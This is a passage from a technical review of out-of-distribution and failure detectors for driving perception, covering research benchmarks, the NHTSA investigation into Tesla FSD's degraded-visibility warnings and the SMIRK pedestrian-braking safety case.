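*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* measures this trade-off for the pixel-rejection method described earlier. For each of three networks trained on Cityscapes, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the outputs for each of the 19 classes, using only pixels the network labelled correctly. When the network labels a new pixel "road", the monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's output to the "road" distribution alone and rejects the label if the distance is too large.

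The paper sets two sample requirements that a safety case might contain. Risk, defined as 1 minus the intersection over union, must be at most 15%, and coverage must be at least 50%. The table gives the percentage of pixels that each network could label while staying within the risk limit.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
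| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Rejecting pixels did not reduce the risk enough on most unfamiliar roads. On BDD100K, the best network had a risk of about 43% with no rejection and 29% after rejecting half the pixels. It had to reject more than 99% of them to reach 15%. The monitor was most useful on KITTI-360, which resembles Cityscapes in location and labelling.

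Some of these errors may be disagreements about labels, because A2D2 divides several classes more finely than Cityscapes does. However, the results are closer to a best case, because the authors varied the threshold over each image's own range of distances, which they describe as infeasible in a moving vehicle. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk, as in the example with ten predictions.

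### Predicting when an object detector misses a person

A monitor that scores boxes can't flag a pedestrian for whom the object detector drew no box. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, try to predict such misses from the image as a whole. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. The object detector YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor reads its internal features at three resolutions.
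2. The foundation model DINO processes the same image and summarises it in 768 numbers.
3. A small trained network merges the YOLOv8 features, relates them to DINO's summary and reduces each side to 64 numbers.
4. The monitor computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of 64 numbers and raises an alarm if it is low.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the small network on COCO photographs of people, labelling an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. Training raises the similarity for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers almost always have a similarity near zero, so the monitor should raise an alarm by default when an image is unlike any of the training images.

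They compared it with OOD scores computed from YOLOv8's features and fitted only to safe images. These included nearest neighbours and ViM, which measures the part of an image's features that the main patterns in the training data don't explain. Another baseline used DINO's summary alone but learned from the same safe and unsafe labels. They set each monitor's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on ordinary images and kept it fixed for the other tests.

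The table shows the percentage of people YOLOv8 detected in the images each monitor accepted. COCO-O contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| DINO alone, with failure labels | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
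| YOLOv8 and DINO combined | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD scores barely separated safe from unsafe images. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the combined monitor. A model can easily miss a person half hidden behind a parked car, even though such a scene is not unusual.

The advantage shrank on COCO-O, where the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.80. Nearest neighbours did better on handmade figures, and ViM did better on sketches. In accepted images, the combined monitor cut the share of missed people by 57% on COCO but by only 16% in bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for new domains too, but its results show 34.2%.

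Much of the gain seems to come from training on failures and combining the two networks' features. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with an ordinary small classifier, recall on COCO fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%.

They do not report the share of all images that the monitor rejects. The 5% covers only false alarms on safe images, and a single missed person makes an image unsafe. The monitor may therefore reject most crowded scenes, which would raise recall but be a serious drawback at a busy crossing. They also tested the monitor on everyday photographs instead of driving data and did not measure the delay from running a second large network.

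### Hazards removed and good predictions discarded

An aviation study gives a fuller account of what monitors cost. Dario and colleagues tested a network that finds the runway in synthetic images of an aircraft's approach, so their figures do not transfer directly to cars. They sort the outcomes into three measures, each a share of all images:

- safety gain: the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image
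- residual hazard: the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image
- availability cost: the network is right and the monitor rejects the image

Their operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The OOD monitor, described earlier, measures brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The error monitor works like Outside-the-Box, with boxes fitted to the features of correct runway detections. Without any monitor, the network made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

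The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the residual hazard if the same number of images were rejected at random.

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Residual hazard, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| OOD | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Error | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.181 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.132 |
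| ODD and error | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.146 |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.120 |

Combining ODD and OOD monitoring cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127. But the two monitors rejected 35% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut the hazard to 0.132. Replacing the OOD monitor with the error monitor gave the same residual hazard as the original pair while discarding about a quarter fewer correct predictions.

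The comparison slightly disadvantages the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the design limits even when the network's output is correct. Even with all three monitors, the system missed about half the errors and discarded 31% of all images even though the network's output for them was correct. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

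### Error monitors under new conditions

An error monitor learns from predictions that its developers have already checked, so it may fail along with the network in new conditions. Dario and colleagues tested this by corrupting the runway images without changing the monitors. In the table, "flagged" is the percentage of images that a monitor rejected, and "caught" is the percentage of the network's errors that were among those images. Both are calculated from the paper's results.

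| Corruption | Images with an error (%) | OOD monitor: flagged | OOD monitor: caught | Error monitor: flagged | Error monitor: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24 | 40 | 37 | 13 | 21 |
| Medium fog | 26 | 79 | 76 | 14 | 22 |
| Dense fog | 29 | 95 | 96 | 17 | 27 |
| Medium frosted blur | 39 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Light noise | 32 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Strong noise | 82 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6 |

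A monitor that flagged images at random would have equal figures for "flagged" and "caught". In fog, the error monitor did better than that but missed at least about three quarters of the errors. In strong noise, it did worse than random flagging and missed 94% of the errors. One likely reason is that it checks only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway.

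The OOD monitor's alarms were barely related to the network's errors in any of these conditions. This hardly mattered in strong noise, because the network was wrong on most images. In dense fog, the monitor rejected nearly every image, even though the network was right on 71% of them. In light fog, it flagged 40% of the images but caught only 37% of the errors.

Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first, then the error monitor on the images it accepts. This order helps with noise, but both monitors missed medium frosted blur.

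### Choosing a threshold without examples of the threat

Developers have to set a monitor's threshold before they know what will go wrong. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, using nine threats like those in Guérin and colleagues' tests. They compared thresholds set on ordinary images alone with thresholds set on ordinary images plus examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

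Thresholds worked best when developers had examples of only the threat that the network would face. Adding examples of the other eight threats diluted these so much that including the right threat no longer made a difference. When developers don't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary images, including the few that the network gets wrong.

One of their examples uses the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 images altered by an adversarial attack. They chose the threshold that best balanced the two columns below.

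| Images used to set the threshold | Errors rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91% | 68% |
| Ordinary images and the same attack | 88% | 71% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | 61% | 84% |

The AUROC was 0.85 in all three cases because the score never changed. But a developer who had prepared for eight other threats would have missed 39% of the errors instead of 9%. The usual practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions also gave a worse balance than optimising the threshold in this way.

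Many detectors have other settings, such as the number of neighbours to compare. Developers often tune these on a set of OOD images. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of tuning set can change which detector performs best. Their alternative uses only the training data. They remove some classes at random, retrain the network on the rest and look for the settings that best detect the removed classes. After repeating this with other classes, they apply the settings with the best average result to the original network.

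On ImageNet, tuning on the removed classes worked about as well as tuning on the OOD images that the benchmark provides, though results tended to be better on near images and worse on far ones. For PLF, a detector with seven settings, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.78 on near images and fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on far ones. All five detectors that Mondal and colleagues tested did somewhat worse on far images. The removed classes come from the same dataset as the remaining ones, so tuning on them prepares a detector better for near unknowns than for far ones.

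The method required 50 retrained networks for CIFAR-10 alone, and Mondal and colleagues warn that segmentation would need far more computation. Removing classes also simulates only unknown objects, so it doesn't help a developer choose settings for fog or a dirty lens.

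## Tesla's degraded-visibility warning under federal investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, fails to warn drivers as it should when glare, fog or airborne dust reduces its cameras' visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and leaves the driver responsible for the car. About 3.2 million Tesla vehicles in the United States have used it. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

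In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering four crashes and 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to the opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

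The investigation has become more specific. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the alleged defect as FSD's failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. The alleged defect is now that FSD's warning system, which the agency calls a "degradation detection system", fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

### Missing and late alerts

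In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency does not say how many crashes involved each failure. In its summaries, it also does not specify which crashes happened in glare, fog or dust, or how far the cameras could see.

NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation, published under the same title, describes further crashes that Tesla's answers revealed. In these crashes too, the system missed the degraded state or alerted the driver too late. In each one, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, a perception failure of which the monitor gave the driver no useful warning.

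The crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months later, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit of Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine came from reports under the standing order or from the media, two came from Tesla, and none came from complaints to NHTSA. The engineering analysis will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

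### How the warning might work

No public document shows that Tesla's warning is an OOD detector of the kind researchers test. In December 2024, Tesla gave NHTSA detailed explanations of FSD's capability in reduced visibility. It asked the agency to keep the material it had marked confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own technology (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024).

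NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a list of questions sent to Tesla on 2 July, is the most informative public source. It names two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The second probably replaced or extended the first, judging by the names. For each version, NHTSA asks how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and what classification threshold Tesla uses. It also asks for ten random examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe.

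NHTSA's questions would fit a classifier trained on labelled images of poor visibility, such as fog. The monitors in Keser and colleagues' fog tests instead learned what ordinary images look like. But the questions don't describe Tesla's design, which may combine several methods.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility depends on whether perception suffers, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar, so it is closer to Guérin and colleagues' out-of-model-scope detection than to OOD detection. The definition covers airborne particles and light sources that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

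Glare and fog are common enough that Tesla's training images very probably include them. An OOD detector might therefore classify a foggy image as in-distribution even when the perception network fails to detect the car ahead.

The system must also warn the driver when it detects poor visibility. NHTSA asks separately about visual alerts, alerts that are both visual and audible, and alerts that never reach the driver. If Tesla uses the last kind, a car could record a degraded view without warning the driver.

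### What Tesla changed

NHTSA's documents mention several changes to the warning or to how the cameras handle poor visibility. The last column gives the main point the documents leave unresolved.

| Date | Change | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and sends a degradation detection system to new and existing cars | How the system recognises a degraded view |
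| From 28 June 2024 | Tesla develops an update to that system | When it reached cars, and which ones |
| 2024 | The "FSD Degraded" alert changes from red to yellow and loses its chime | Why Tesla made the change |
| December 2024 | Release notes for FSD 13.2.1 mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked cameras | Whether this affects the warning |
| By April 2025 | Tesla announces "direct photon counting" to deal with glare | Which cars and software versions use it |

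Tesla started work on the June 2024 update the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. This suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six, and it might not have prevented the three.

Removing the chime could make an alert easier to miss, especially for a driver who is not looking at the screen. NHTSA has asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. Without the date of the change, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether removing the chime contributed to any of the crashes.

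Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that photon counting eliminates camera degradation from glare. If so, it would reduce the need for a warning in low sun. As NHTSA reports it, the claim does not cover fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. The agency also asks whether Tesla adjusted the warning's thresholds after introducing photon counting, since a threshold chosen for one kind of image may not suit another.

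NHTSA is also interested in an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the warning and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

### Recognising a named condition in time

The nine crashes suggest that it is difficult to recognise a partial loss of visibility while the driver can still act. They provide little evidence about unforeseen hazards, because glare, fog and dust are easy to name in advance. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, for instance, already require a system to recognise fog and mist.

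Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in haze, and its cameras can first make out a stopped vehicle at 100 metres. A driver who takes two seconds to react covers 56 metres before braking. Braking at the 4 m/s² used earlier takes another 96 metres, for a total of 152 metres. Braking twice as hard would still bring the total to 104 metres. An alert that comes when the obstacle appears is therefore too late, so the system has to react to the haze itself.

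In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to divide the delay into the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises it, the time from recognition to the alert, and the time from the alert to FSD switching off. It also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The answers could explain why some alerts came just before a crash. Perhaps the score crossed the threshold only when visibility had become very poor, which would match the research monitors that caught dense fog but missed light fog. The system might instead require several consecutive images to cross the threshold, or detect the problem early but delay the alert. Low sun can also blind a camera suddenly after a bend, which would leave any monitor little time. The public documents are not detailed enough to choose between these explanations, so the case is not clear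 evidence of a failure on near-distribution inputs.

### Misses and false alarms

Crash reports cannot show how often the warning works, because a driver who receives a timely alert and takes over usually has no crash to report. Nine failures would mean that the warning worked 90% of the time if FSD had encountered 90 dangerous stretches of poor visibility, but 99.9% of the time if it had encountered 9,000. Crash reports also omit failures that did not cause a crash, for example because the road was empty.

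NHTSA has asked for some of the missing figures, including the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correctly accepted inputs for both versions of the failsafe. These would give a detection rate, but only for the data Tesla used to measure it. The agency also wants monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, but total mileage does not show how far cars drove in fog or glare.

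NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking related to reduced visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. Raising the threshold of any score-based detector would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Needless braking can also lead to an investigation. On the day of the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Tesla vehicles, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A manufacturer under scrutiny for both kinds of error can't satisfy the regulator only by making its system more or less sensitive.

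### The driver's role and Tesla's response

When the investigation began, Fortune's *fog dust and sun glare are causing tesla crashes* (2024) reported that Tesla had repeatedly said FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This makes the driver the main safeguard in poor visibility. But a driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well enough in low sun and not realise that the cameras can't.

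In 2024, NHTSA wrote that some drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain (ODD), which here means deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of 15 public statements about FSD is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

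NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) notes that Tesla is developing an automated driving system based on FSD. A vehicle using that system without a driver would have to slow down or stop by itself when it detects degraded visibility, because no driver would be there to respond to an on-screen alert.

Tesla has settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in Arizona involving a Model Y using FSD. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, the company said it had changed the cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators.

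Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The August deadline still applied to the questions about delays, the removed chime, and the numbers of misses and false alarms. By early December, none of the answers had become public, and NHTSA had announced no recall, closure or new finding.

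## A pedestrian braking safety case and conditions nobody listed

Tesla keeps the design of its visibility warning confidential, but the developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, published their source code, training images and test results. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. An OOD detector supports part of that argument.

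### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately minimal. The car drives on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daytime weather, at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person sitting or lying on the road is out of scope.

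SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds.
2. The object detector YOLOv5 searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, the OOD detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects physical nonsense, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check agrees, the car brakes with full force.

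The OOD detector can therefore cancel braking but never start it. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking. They used the OOD detector to prevent ghost braking.

In most of the systems described so far, an OOD alarm makes the vehicle more cautious, but in SMIRK it leaves the decision to the driver. An unfamiliar obstacle that YOLOv5 does not mistake for a pedestrian never reaches the OOD detector, because SMIRK's developers assume other systems in the car will handle large animals and other obstacles.

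### A threshold set with cylinders

The OOD detector is an autoencoder, which should redraw familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For $n$ pixel values $x_i$ and redrawn values $\hat{x}_i$, the score is the mean squared error:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses each input to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error $E$ exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 16 out of 255 brightness levels.

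Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's threshold at 0.004 because that value rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers in the set, which were simulated cylinders crossing the road. Unlike the usual threshold, SMIRK's therefore depends on an example of what the detector should reject.

Simple shapes also determined which pixels the autoencoder receives. It originally received the whole image, and this version showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a shape on the road hardly changed the score. Suppose the squared error is normally 0.003 and rises to 0.04 on an unfamiliar object. If the object fills 1% of the image, the average error is 0.0034, which is below the threshold. If it fills half of a smaller crop, the average error is 0.0215.

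The developers therefore gave the autoencoder only the contents of YOLOv5's box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The crop makes a cylinder stand out but removes most of the sky and landscape, where fog and darkness would be easiest to notice. Borg and colleagues report no tests of the final version in either condition.

They also switched off the OOD detector for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians. They attribute this failure to the small number of close-up training images.

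### The construction worker

The simulator's catalogue had eight pedestrian figures and five shapes. Borg and colleagues split them among three datasets so that each test used figures and shapes not used in development.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
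| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

A separate team ran the verification test. The next table counts images in which the pedestrian or shape was within 80 metres. A false positive is a box around a shape or a badly fitting box around a pedestrian.

| Dataset | OOD detector | False positives | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Off | 444 | 173 |
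| Internal test | On | 13 | 193 |
| Verification | Off | 330 | 210 |
| Verification | On | 23 | 2,972 |

The OOD detector rejected every shape that YOLOv5 had mistaken for a pedestrian. It also caused 20 additional misses in the internal test and 2,762 in the verification test, or nine for every false positive removed in the latter. That ratio would be different on a real road, because about 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian.

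The additional misses included 2,546 images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The autoencoder had learned from people in casual and business clothes, so his work clothes probably made him look unfamiliar. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three figures appear equally often at that range, the OOD detector rejected about 9% of the worker's images there. Borg and colleagues discuss the lower accuracy on distant children but not this result.

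SMIRK missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, still within its limit of 7%. Another requirement limits the share of five-image sequences in which SMIRK misses the pedestrian at least twice. The OOD detector raised this share from 0.13% to 2.3%. The limit was first stated as 1%, but the results table uses 3%, so SMIRK meets only the looser limit.

Once the OOD detector flags an object as an anomaly, SMIRK continues to treat it as one. If the detector flags a construction worker in the first image, SMIRK will not brake for him at all.

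The complete system did better in simulated drives. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoiding a collision in 23, and never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes. It also passed when Borg and colleagues repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. The construction worker appears in four of the scenarios, or eight counting the repeats. Eight successes are too few to rule out a problem, since a system that failed in 31% of such encounters would still pass eight independent tests about 5% of the time.

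### What the safety case claims

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items of evidence for a machine-learning component. They conclude that they have sufficient evidence that SMIRK's machine learning is safe within its ODD. They also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They acknowledge that the simulator limits their evidence. Only what they script appears on the road, so there are very few kinds of non-pedestrian objects. All the shapes also share one simplified radar signature. They believe the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, but expect that the data and deployment work would have to change the most.

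Their overall claim is therefore narrow, but the OOD detector must reject false positives that do "not resemble the training data", a broad category that includes mattresses, deer and rubbish bags as well as pyramids. The evidence that it does so is limited to five geometric shapes.

### From chosen tests to unchosen conditions

Nobody can test a detector on every unlisted condition, but testing it on a random sample of them could support a general claim. If a detector catches all of $n$ independently sampled hazards, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a miss rate below 1% would therefore take about 300 hazards, and below 0.01% about 30,000. SMIRK's thousands of shape images do not count as thousands of independently sampled hazards, because they show only five objects, which the developers chose from a catalogue.

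The sample would have to come from the roads where the vehicle will drive, and the developers could not use it to tune the detector. Even then, the result would apply only while the roads and the vehicle's software stayed much the same.

SMIRK illustrates why an OOD detector's success on chosen shifts is not enough. In the internal test, the detector seemed to reduce performance very little. The verification test was similar in design and used the same simulator, road and weather, but changing the pedestrians' clothes made the reduction more than a hundred times larger.

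Results also depend on how developers trained the perception network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, each trained differently. OOD detection improved as the classifiers became more accurate, then declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every version. A manufacturer that retrains its network therefore can't assume earlier tests of the detector still apply.

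*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects more generally that researchers evaluate OOD detectors only on test sets, which do not establish how accurate a detector will be on real inputs. A car on a motorway also can't pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. Mathematical guarantees would not depend on test sets, but they need assumptions, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs.

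Evidence is easier to get for named conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that groups images by weather, scene, time of day and contrast, and estimates how often the perception network errs in each group. If 40 of 1,000 images from clear daytime streets contain an error, the estimated rate is 4%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a safety case can use that figure. But if nobody labelled the images for dried mud on the lens, the monitor can't learn a rule about it.

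### Whether a detector needs a list

Defenders of OOD detectors can reply that a detector models only familiar data, so it needs no list of unfamiliar conditions. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that developers often cannot anticipate what will be unusual, but that methods that draw a boundary around ordinary data can reveal it anyway.

SMIRK partly supports this reply. Its developers set the OOD detector's threshold with cylinders, and the detector then rejected spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids without needing examples of those shapes.

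A detector can operate without a list of conditions even when nobody knows how well it will work on conditions outside the tests. SMIRK's developers also had certain hazards in mind when they designed its detector. They chose the crop because it worked for shapes, and dropped a version that had shown promise in fog and darkness. A team more worried about fog might have made the opposite choice. Mondal and colleagues note that developers usually choose tuning examples ad hoc because they can't foresee what the system will meet.

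An input outside the boundary is not necessarily dangerous or irrelevant. The autoencoder flagged a construction worker as unfamiliar, which was correct given its training data but wrong for a system that should brake for people. Models of ordinary data also have the limits that Li and colleagues found.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an OOD detector will catch some conditions nobody listed and can make a vehicle safer by an unknown amount. A safety case can include the detector as an extra safeguard, but not as a known reduction in risk.

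### 1,800 false alarms an hour

An OOD detector that runs continuously also has to avoid frequent false alarms. At ten images per second, the minimum rate in SMIRK's requirements, a camera produces 36,000 images an hour. The usual threshold wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, or 1,800 an hour, which is one every two seconds. SMIRK avoids most of these false alarms by running its OOD detector only when the radar and YOLOv5 have already reported a pedestrian in the car's path.

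A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. A threshold that allows only one false alarm an hour flags about 0.003% of ordinary images. If scores follow a bell curve and a hazard raises them by three standard deviations, the usual threshold catches 91% of images of the hazard and the stricter one catches 15%.

Developers can instead require several alarms in a row. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, five consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 90 hours. But successive images are not independent. Borg and colleagues therefore kept all images from one sequence together when they split their development data, so that near-copies would not appear in both training and validation.

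If the false alarms come from unusual shadows that each last three seconds, the 1,800 alarms form 60 bursts of 30 images. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove none of these bursts, and the vehicle would still react once a minute.

Averaging scores has the same limitation. If the scores of neighbouring images have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation fades steadily as images get further apart in time, averaging 100 images recorded over ten seconds reduces random variation only as much as averaging about three independent images would.

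Both methods can also miss a brief hazard. Suppose a detector averages its score over ten images, and an object that raises the score by four standard deviations appears only in the last three. The average rises by 1.2 standard deviations. If the ten images are so similar that averaging hardly reduces the normal variation, the chance of an alarm falls from 99% for a single image to 33% for the average. Waiting for five alarms in a row takes at least 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 8 metres.

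Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring over several time spans, using short ones to detect a mattress or a sudden lighting failure and long ones to detect gradual changes such as plant growth around an agricultural robot.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because its perception is inadequate. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, developers first test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known scenarios. Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, and decide whether the risk is small enough.

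The standard therefore accepts an incomplete list but requires an estimate of what it leaves out. One classic method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of object seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a test fleet records 10,000 objects on the road and 20 kinds appear only once, about 0.2% of future encounters should involve a new kind. The estimate does not measure how often an OOD detector will catch these new kinds.

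Henriksson (2023) writes in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation at the time. ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions, is also a poor fit because, for the most serious hazards, about two thirds of its software techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. Henriksson suggests using risk-coverage curves to connect a detector's performance with safety requirements.

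Regulators mostly start from named conditions, such as the weather and lighting in the EU and UN rules. A tester can check whether a vehicle detects fog by driving it in fog, but can't design a test for a condition nobody has thought of. NHTSA's investigation of late and missing warnings in Tesla vehicles suggests that even named conditions are difficult to detect.

### Collecting data after deployment

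Emergency responses are only one use for an OOD detector. Hodge and colleagues describe roles for it throughout a system's life:

- While developers prepare data, it can reveal gaps and wrong labels.
- During training and testing, it can locate parts of the ODD that the network handles poorly. Developers can then collect more data or narrow the ODD.
- In service, it can alert a person or start a fallback.
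- Over months of operation, it can reveal that the environment has changed, so that the network, the detector and the safety case all need updating.

A detector can also select images for the next round of training, which is useful because a vehicle can't store everything it records. One German project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, or roughly 1.7 terabytes per hour at 50 km/h. Storing only the 5% of data that a detector flags would reduce that to about 83 gigabytes per hour.

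A false alarm does little harm in this role because it wastes storage and labelling time instead of stopping the car. Developers can therefore use a lower threshold than they would for braking. The detector also does not have to catch every unusual object, since a kind of trailer it misses once may trigger an alarm the next time one appears.

A detector that consistently overlooks thin mist will never select images of it for retraining, so the next training set will lack them too. Recording a small random sample of unflagged images would help correct this and would let engineers estimate how much the detector misses. Neither way of collecting images protects the vehicle the first time it encounters a hazard.

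### When camera and lidar disagree

A system can also check two perception models against each other. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the class, distance and size of objects reported by a camera model and a lidar model. It checks only objects within a zone around the vehicle that depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, and it raises an alarm when a difference exceeds a set limit.

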